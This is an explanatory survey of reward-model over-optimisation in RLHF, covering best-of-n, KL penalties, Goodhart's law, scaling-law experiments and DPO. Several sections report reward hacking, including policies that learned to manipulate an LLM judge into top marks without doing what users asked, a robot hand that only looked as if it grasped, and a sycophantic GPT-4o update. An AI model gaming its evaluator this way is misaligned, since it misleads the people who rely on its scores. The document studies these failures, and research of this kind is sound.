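# Over-optimisation of learned reward models and the role of search in generating training labels

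## Learned rewards, search and labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number meant to track how good a person would find that answer. AI developers use reward models in place of human judges because human judgement is slow and expensive, and a language model in training produces far more text than anyone could read. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

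The score is a proxy for the quality developers want, so the score is called the proxy reward and the quality is called the true reward. Both rise under light optimisation, but under heavy optimisation the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls. This is over-optimisation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave an early demonstration. Researchers optimised several policies against one reward model to different degrees, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. (A policy is the model being optimised, seen as a probability distribution over outputs.) Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and at the extreme the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

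Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy also does well on new examples, as long as the reward model scores them. Lambert's example is an update to GPT-4o that reached users on 25 April 2025 and that OpenAI withdrew three days later. OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model validated nearly anything users said, including one user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. Yet it had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in a trial had preferred it.

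A reward model learns about people's preferences mostly from its labels, the training data that records how good an output is. Usually the labelled output is a plain sample from some model. A developer can also search, which means generating many candidate outputs, moves or plans and choosing among them by score. Search finds outputs that plain sampling almost never does, including some that an over-optimised policy would produce. It is not obvious whether labels made this way reduce or worsen over-optimisation, partly because search can be used at three quite different points in the labelling.

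### Learning a score from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. In some domains people found such choices easier to give than absolute scores. To turn choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each output y gets a score r(y), and the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

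P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two options have equal reward scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

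Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. In the summarisation work the researchers took a language model, added a layer that outputs one number, and fed it both summaries from each comparison. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores the preferred summary one point below the other, it has given the person's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If it scores the preferred summary three points above, the loss is 0.05. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. The summarisation tests used up to 64,000 comparisons.

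Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. A more serious limit is that the comparisons determine scores only for outputs similar to those that people compared. For other outputs, the model extrapolates from whatever features happened to predict people's choices. Length was one such feature in the summarisation work. When labellers had improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A bias of that size does little damage while summaries stay at ordinary lengths, but it does more once a policy is rewarded for writing long ones. This is a problem of coverage,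 which is how well the labelled outputs include those that the optimised policy will produce.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

With a reward model in hand, developers usually optimise against it in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm shifts probability towards answers that scored well. Left to itself this process would drift wherever the scores are high, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. In the summarisation work the full reward for answer y to prompt x was

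R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Its unit is the nat. A policy that confines itself to a tenth of what it used to produce, in the old proportions, has moved by log 10, or 2.3 nats. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to those that the reward model saw in training.

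*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to the penalised problem. The ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), which is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Real training runs only approximate this policy.

In the other method, best-of-n, the developer draws n answers from the starting model, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change. This is the simplest kind of search, and it works well. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI researchers built a model that answers questions using a web browser, and people preferred its best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time.

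Best-of-n also moves the output distribution by a known amount:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling can be derived from u, the fraction of plain samples that a given output beats on proxy reward. For a plain sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the winner among n samples it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over winners, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

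Because the distance grows only logarithmically with n, increasing it through best-of-n soon takes a lot of compute. In its summarisation work and similar settings, OpenAI could typically push reinforcement learning to about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Reaching that distance with best-of-n would take an n of around 60,000, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*.

Many papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound. A model with two equally likely answers can move at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The correction hardly matters for long texts, because any exact wording is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include duplicates.

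### Goodhart's law

Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

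- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest measurement means choosing partly for noise. The winner's true quality falls short of its score.
- Extremal: selection leads to extreme cases, where the relation between measure and goal that held in ordinary cases no longer does.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the measure, or on something linked to it, and the intervention breaks the link. A teacher who alters the marks on a test raises the marks and teaches nobody anything.
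- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the measure.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall of true quality, using a larger reward model in place of people. They also applied the four kinds to reward models. Answer length illustrates two of them. An extremal case would be one where longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model goes on favouring length beyond the point where it helps. In a causal case, informative answers might merely tend to be long, so padding raises the score without adding information. Gao and colleagues thought their own models too weak for adversarial strategies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of the judge and rewriting of tests among the known ways of raising a score.

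The regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law matter most for the shape of the over-optimisation curve. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between them to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

### Noise and rare overrated outputs

Suppose the true quality of a model's outputs follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds independent standard normal noise. Proxy scores then have variance 2. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the best of 16 samples has an expected proxy score of 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50. Gao and colleagues show that, when both means are zero, expected true quality is the proxy score multiplied by true quality's share of the total variance. That share is one half here, so the winner's expected true quality is about 1.25. With n = 1,000 samples, the figures are 4.58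 and 2.29. Half of the expected proxy gain is noise at every n, but expected true quality keeps rising as n grows.

Now suppose one in every 1,000 outputs is of a type that the reward model badly overrates, with a proxy score of 10 and a true quality of −5. Ordinary outputs practically never reach a proxy score of 10, so a bad output is selected whenever the n draws include at least one. The probability that they do is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

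| n | KL (nats) | True quality, noise only | Chance that the winner is a bad output | Proxy score, bad outputs included | True quality, bad outputs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 2.62 | 1.15 |
| 40 | 2.7 | 1.53 | 3.9% | 3.33 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 400 | 5.0 | 2.10 | 33% | 6.11 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.29 | 63% | 8.01 | −2.32 |

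True quality peaks near n = 40, and by n = 400 the selected output is worse on average than one picked at random, even though the proxy score keeps rising. The decline comes from rare overrated outputs, since noise alone would only waste effort. These outputs are also hard to spot beforehand. Across samples drawn without selection, the correlation between proxy and true quality is 0.65, compared with 0.71 with noise only, and few developers would see that as a warning.

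Best-of-n uses only the ranking of outputs, so the size of the overrating is irrelevant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 2%, an acceptability of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0.64, so it narrowly ranks first. Best-of-4 raises expected acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47.

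Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty differs because its ideal policy weights each output by an exponential of its score. If the earlier bad outputs have a proxy score of 10 and β = 1, this policy is 5.9 nats from the starting policy, the same distance as best-of-1,000, but it produces a bad output 89% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. If the bad outputs scored 7, their share under the same β would fall to 29%, while best-of-1,000 would still pick one 63% of the time.

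Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that how far the example generalises depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how fast large errors become rare. If the error is independent of true quality and has a light tail, with large errors dying off at least exponentially, then loosening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided it has no ceiling. If the tail is heavy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true quality. To raise the average proxy reward by roughly c, such a policy gives outputs with an error above some huge threshold t a total probability of c/t. The KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

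Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. This is only mildly reassuring, because their guarantee also requires independence, which they expect to fail in practice. It fails in the example above because, although no error exceeds 15 points apart from ordinary noise, the 15-point errors all fall on the worst outputs.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Over-optimisation can do harm without a special class of bad outputs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses questions with checkable answers by comparing the top scores of correct and incorrect answers. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and the incorrect answers'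 scores are spread widely enough, the highest scores belong mostly to incorrect answers, so choosing the highest-scoring of a large number of samples will usually select an incorrect one.

### Three places for search in labelling

Suppose the developers in the example want to find the bad outputs before optimising. Only one in every 1,000 plain samples is bad, so labelling a hundred of them gives a less than 10% chance of finding even one. If the developers instead label a hundred best-of-1,000 winners, about 63 will be bad. This takes the same number of labels but more computation, because producing a hundred winners requires generating 100,000 outputs. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation as a push into regions where the evaluator had little training data, and search reaches those regions before the policy does. The label's content, though, depends on what the developers do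 with the winner.

Researchers can ask an outside judge to label the outputs that search finds. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) did this on a large scale. Alongside 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of ordinary samples, it collected 52,000 comparisons from models whose answers a reward model had picked, most often as the best of 16. Search selected the answers, but the information in the labels came from the people who compared them. Such labels cannot correct a blind spot that the judge shares with the reward model, and Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. *WebGPT* trained its reward model mainly on outputs of imitation-trained policies and on best-of-n winners. It suggested that this may have made the reward model more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement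 learning, but this was one of several possible explanations and its effect was not isolated. Later experiments on which outputs experts should label address the matter more directly.

Search can also produce the label's value without a judge. A program looks ahead from a position in a game, or from a half-finished solution, and records how good the outcome was as the value of the starting point. Some of the information in that value may come from outside any learned model, such as from the rules of the game, a simulator, or a checker that separates right answers from wrong ones. Some may come from the learned scorer itself, if the program stops looking ahead at some depth and uses the scorer's estimate. Most such labels mix the two, in proportions that differ greatly between systems.

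Developers can instead train a model to imitate the winning output, which is a form of distillation. The label is then the output itself. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 2 used best-of-n outputs as a teacher, and that several groups have since trained models to reproduce best-of-n behaviour without the repeated sampling. The policy produces the candidates and the scorer chooses among them, so anything the label adds to what the policy already produced must come from the scorer, whether that is a reward model, a person or an exact test.

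The same search can lead to different training signals, depending on how its results are labelled. A competent judge would label one bad best-of-1,000 winner −5, while a procedure that stored the proxy's own estimate would label it 10. A procedure that imitated winners would attach no number and would teach the model to write more like it. Real cases are less clear-cut, since judges make mistakes, some searches use evidence from the world as well as the scorer, and some scorers are exact.

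Plain samples from a policy already optimised against the proxy reach the same outputs as search. Drawing one such sample involves no choice among candidates, so it is not search in the narrow sense, but the optimisation has already shifted probability towards those outputs. In the example with β = 1, a single draw from the optimised policy is bad 89% of the time, more often than the best of 1,000 draws from the original policy. Anthropic's data include 22,000 comparisons from models optimised in this way, which the company updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. Interpreting a comparison of search with plain sampling therefore requires knowing which policy produced the plain samples.

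## OpenAI's 2022 measurement with a stand-in for human judgement

Plotting true quality against the amount of optimisation takes a great many human judgements, because the effects are small, each curve needs many points, and comparing reward models requires many curves. In 2022 Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. They could then score as many outputs as they liked, and much of the later work on over-optimisation uses their method or their formulas.

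### A reward model in place of people

The researchers based their setup on InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained from human feedback to follow instructions. Their policy was a version of GPT-3, usually with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), that had first been trained to imitate human-written answers. InstructGPT's own reward model, with 6 billion parameters, served as the gold reward model, so its score for an answer was defined as that answer's true reward.

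The rest followed the usual steps of RLHF. The researchers sampled 100,000 pairs of answers from the policy and marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised the policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. To make the scores comparable, they shifted them all so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

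These labels were more consistent than human ones. The answer with the higher gold score always won, even when the two scores were nearly tied, whereas people disagree with each other and with themselves. The proxies' errors therefore came from their limited size and data, not from inconsistent labelling. The labelled answers were also all sampled without search, which was used only later, as one way of optimising against a finished proxy.

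The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions, and the results for a single question can be very uneven. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked the answers, the best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

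### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root makes sense because KL divergence grows with the square of a shift. Moving a normal distribution by δ standard deviations costs δ²/2 nats, so d is proportional to the size of the move. After trying various formulas, they settled on these:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

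reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficients α and β differ by method and proxy. Broadly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how fast the gains erode. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which the literature also writes as β.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), and substituting that distance into the formula gives a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that point the factor α − β log d equals β, so the height is β times the distance.

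| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Share of the peak gain left at twice the peak distance | 0% | 61% |

Doubling the distance quadruples the KL divergence. At four times the KL divergence that maximises its gold reward, a best-of-n policy has lost all its gain, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning keeps most of its gain. However, best-of-n declines slowly as n grows. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at 1.0 at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to the best of about 147 samples. It is still 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, and it falls to zero at about 24 million samples per question.

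The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new results well. They also tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each curve and checking it against the rest, but they had chosen that formula after seeing the whole curves.

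The reinforcement-learning formula also wrongly implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed this but made the extrapolations substantially worse. When the researchers tried powers of d instead, small exponents worked best, and such powers behave almost like a logarithm. The logarithm is therefore justified only by its fit to the data. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

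The curve can also take shapes other than a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so best-of-n can never do systematic harm. The paper lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery as other possibilities, drawing on work by Khalaf and colleagues. The best-of-n formula can produce all of these if α and β are allowed to be negative. Both came out positive for these reward models, but they need not be positive for every imperfect proxy.

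### Reading the coefficients

Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to different kinds of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and α is usually smaller than the slope of that rise, a difference they interpret as regressional Goodhart. The noise-only example in the previous section behaves this way. From n = 16 upwards, its proxy score is almost 1.9 times d, its true quality is a little over 0.9 times d, and β is practically zero.

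Noise of that kind never lowers true quality, so it cannot explain β. The researchers think β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce kinds of output that were not in the proxy's training data. If so, a lower β indicates a more robust reward model.

The interpretation is plausible, but a good fit does not establish it. The researchers acknowledge that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these curves. Still, the steady decline that Gao and colleagues measured fits better with many kinds of overrated output spread across many prompts, some common and some very rare, than with the single class of badly overrated outputs in the earlier example. Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward divided by d falls in a straight line as d grows. In the earlier example, that ratio falls gently and then steeply, from 0.85 at n = 16 to 0.59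 at n = 100 and −0.95 at n = 1,000.

### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards, which peaked at higher KL divergences. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly and approximately logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Small reductions in β matter more for reinforcement learning because its peak depends on the exponential of α/β. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, cutting β by a tenth raises the reinforcement-learning peak by about 17% and moves it from 16 nats to 28. The same cut raises the best-of-n peak by only 11% and the KL divergence at that peak by 23%.

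More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The last two cases used the same number of training steps, so the improvement came from the new comparisons. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

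The coefficients varied less regularly with data than with size, and Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later supplied one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Gao and colleagues did find weak evidence for a simpler rule, that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

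The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimising each against a small proxy and again against a larger one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. With only two policy sizes, however, the evidence is limited.

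The most awkward result for standard practice was that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty made the policy settle at some divergence, with much the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run there. The researchers therefore turned the penalty off in all their other reinforcement-learning runs. They warned, however, that the result might depend heavily on training settings. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), already discourages large steps away from the most recent policy, and this seemed to limit over-optimisation better than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

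A KL penalty that acts like early stopping still has some value, because a developer who has no gold model cannot see the peak and does not know when to stop. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate that led to over-optimisation when the researchers rewarded varied output instead. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out a different weakness of the KL penalty, which is that keeping the policy near its starting point is not quite the same as keeping it where the reward model is reliable. The penalty can only help to the extent that the two regions overlap.

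### Search compared with training

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Best-of-n only chooses among answers from the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning begins from the policy that the last step produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

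The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score. Early on, reinforcement learning needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaks higher. In this experiment, the gold score depended mainly on how far each method had raised the proxy score, so search was neither safer nor more dangerous than training as a way of using a proxy.

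Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how hard different methods optimise, because it counts every change in the policy, including changes unrelated to reward. Suppose a policy opens one answer in a thousand with a particular greeting, and training makes it open every answer that way while changing nothing else. The policy has moved 6.9 nats, further than best-of-1,000 moves it, with no effect on quality. Training that only stops the policy from giving the worse half of its answers moves it 0.69 nats, yet raises average quality by 0.8 standard deviations if quality is normally distributed. The share of KL divergence unrelated to reward seems stable enough within one method to give clean curves, but it can differ enormously between methods.

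The same caution applies when a developer labels best-of-n winners to try to correct a reward model before reinforcement learning begins. Choosing n so that the winners have the same KL divergence from the starting policy as the trained policy will have is a poor way to match the two, and often impossible, because n would have to be astronomically large. Matching them on proxy score is easier to defend, though two sets of outputs with equal scores can still contain different mistakes.

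### What the gold model leaves out

In these experiments, the gap between the proxy and gold models represents the gap between a reward model and its human labellers. The design leaves out a further gap that exists in real use, between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In a milder case, the gold model scored "a sponge", the obvious answer to the riddle, below the pothole answer.

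The stand-in may also be too easy to imitate. The gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, and the researchers note that correlations between reward models could keep the results from applying to human judgement. If a proxy shares the gold model's errors, both will give high scores to outputs that a person would reject, and the measured curve will understate over-optimisation.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also uses a stronger model as its gold judge, offers a partial defence of this approach. A fixed bias shifts the judge's whole curve up or down by a constant, so it cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. This argument fails if the bias changes during training. For example, a judge that slightly overrates confident writing will in effect become more biased as a policy learns to write more confidently. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization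 from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead uses several human ratings of each item to predict how much a given proxy will improve outputs. However, its predictions cover only small changes from the starting policy, and over-optimisation happens after larger ones.

The experiments also left out strategic manipulation, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might break down once models became capable of it. They were similarly cautious about repeated rounds of labelling, where the reinforcement-learning formula gives a prediction only under simplifying assumptions.

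### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now train on comparisons directly, without first building a reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), turns round the formula given earlier for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting this reward into the usual loss for comparisons gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

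loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]).

The policy thus acts as its own reward model, and training neither samples new answers nor queries a separate scorer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation still occurs without a separate proxy. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4, in place of human judges, compared the new summaries with the ones in the dataset. For all three methods, the new summaries' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most runs did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, so they started getting worse before seeing any comparison twice.

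The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which has the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate as d increases, but they do not show that the formula's logarithm is the right way to describe that curve.

Model size also had a clearer effect than in the 2022 experiment. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or none with IPO. This need not contradict the earlier result on policy size, because in direct methods one network is both policy and reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models were more robust.

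Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to datasets containing only a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Their smallest example has three answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B meets this condition, but so does one that always gives C, which nobody has labelled. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability onto unlabelled sequences, while labelled sequences, including preferred ones, became less likely.

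*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) repeated the measurement with a gold reward model instead of GPT-4 and found the same pattern, with performance peaking after 30–40% of the data.

### Repeats with newer models

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026), is the closest recent repeat of the reinforcement-learning experiment. The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. In place of conventional reward models, they trained LLM judges, which are language models that read an answer and mark it, here from 0 to 9. The judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and learned from the gold judge's marks on about 164,000 examples, whose answers came from a pool of other models. The researchers then trained three different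 policies against these judges.

The 2022 pattern returned with judges that gave a mark straight away. Most policies eventually earned the top mark from the judge that trained them, while their marks from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger proxies had in 2022, but neither the largest judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Policies trained against the larger judges that reasoned in writing before giving a mark kept improving their gold scores, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. When the researchers read the outputs of the policy built on Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, they found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned a form of response that manipulated the gold judge into giving a high mark. The same method worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and which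 preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This is close to the manipulation that Gao and colleagues had set aside, and it needed only a fairly small model. It also exposes a weakness of the gold-model method, because the gold score alone would have indicated success.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar experiment on short stories. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and had learned from Reddit votes, with which it agreed 79% of the time on new pairs of stories. Smaller judges learned from its choices and then compared fresh pairs of stories from the policy, which trained on the results with DPO. In one run, policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters and the judge reasoned before choosing. Between steps 320 and 460 the policy's rating from its own judge rose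 from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. (These are Elo-style ratings on two separate scales, so only the directions can be compared.)

Policy size mattered here, contrary to the 2022 result. Against the same reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. But these peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, and a larger policy may have moved further in each step. The researchers could not settle this, because part of their surviving KL data had been smoothed and they did not trust curves fitted to it. With a judge that did not reason first, a weaker KL penalty generally gave better gold ratings over the range they tried, as would be expected if those runs stopped before their peak.

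The two experiments gave opposite results on whether judges should reason before marking. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning judges produced the policies with the best gold scores. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, judges that answered directly did better in seven of eight matched comparisons, even though the reasoning judges had agreed with the gold judge more often beforehand. A possible explanation is that the more successful judges in each experiment worked like the gold judge, which reasoned before marking in the first experiment and answered directly in the second. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, the usual collapse returned. Some of a proxy's apparent robustness may therefore come from its resemblance to a particular gold model, which is the correlation that worried Gao and colleagues.

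A panel of different judges reduces that risk. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to satisfy rubrics, written lists of criteria for a good answer. One model checked the criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic checked them again afterwards. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the benchmark score was still rising when training stopped. Wrongly credited criteria grew by about the same amount for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion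 parameters, which agrees with the 2022 finding on policy size.

These three experiments confirm that reward from the training judge can keep rising after the reference score peaks, but none refits the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a failure that a better judge could not fix. Models that marked answers against the rubric preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge, while models that judged without a rubric preferred the original policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

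## MIT's 2026 measurement of labels against optimisation

OpenAI's 2022 experiment produced no law relating true reward to the number of comparisons. A developer who has paid for a fixed number of comparisons needs such a law to decide how hard to optimise against the resulting reward model. Aouad and colleagues, three researchers at MIT, proposed one in September 2026. They proved an upper limit on the true reward achievable with a given number of comparisons, and checked the shape of that limit against a large gold reward model.

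### The ceiling

The proof uses a deliberately simple setting. Each possible response has a gold reward R, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An annotator compares M pairs of responses. A new prompt then arrives, for which each response is a relevant answer with probability p, and a policy picks one of the relevant responses using the comparisons. Let Δ be the policy's average gain in gold reward over a starting policy that has no information about rewards, and let K be the most KL divergence, in nats, that the developer allows between the two. Then

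Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The probability p is also a rough measure of how much labels for one prompt help with another. The ceiling applies no matter how the policy uses the comparisons, so a better training method for the reward model can't raise it.

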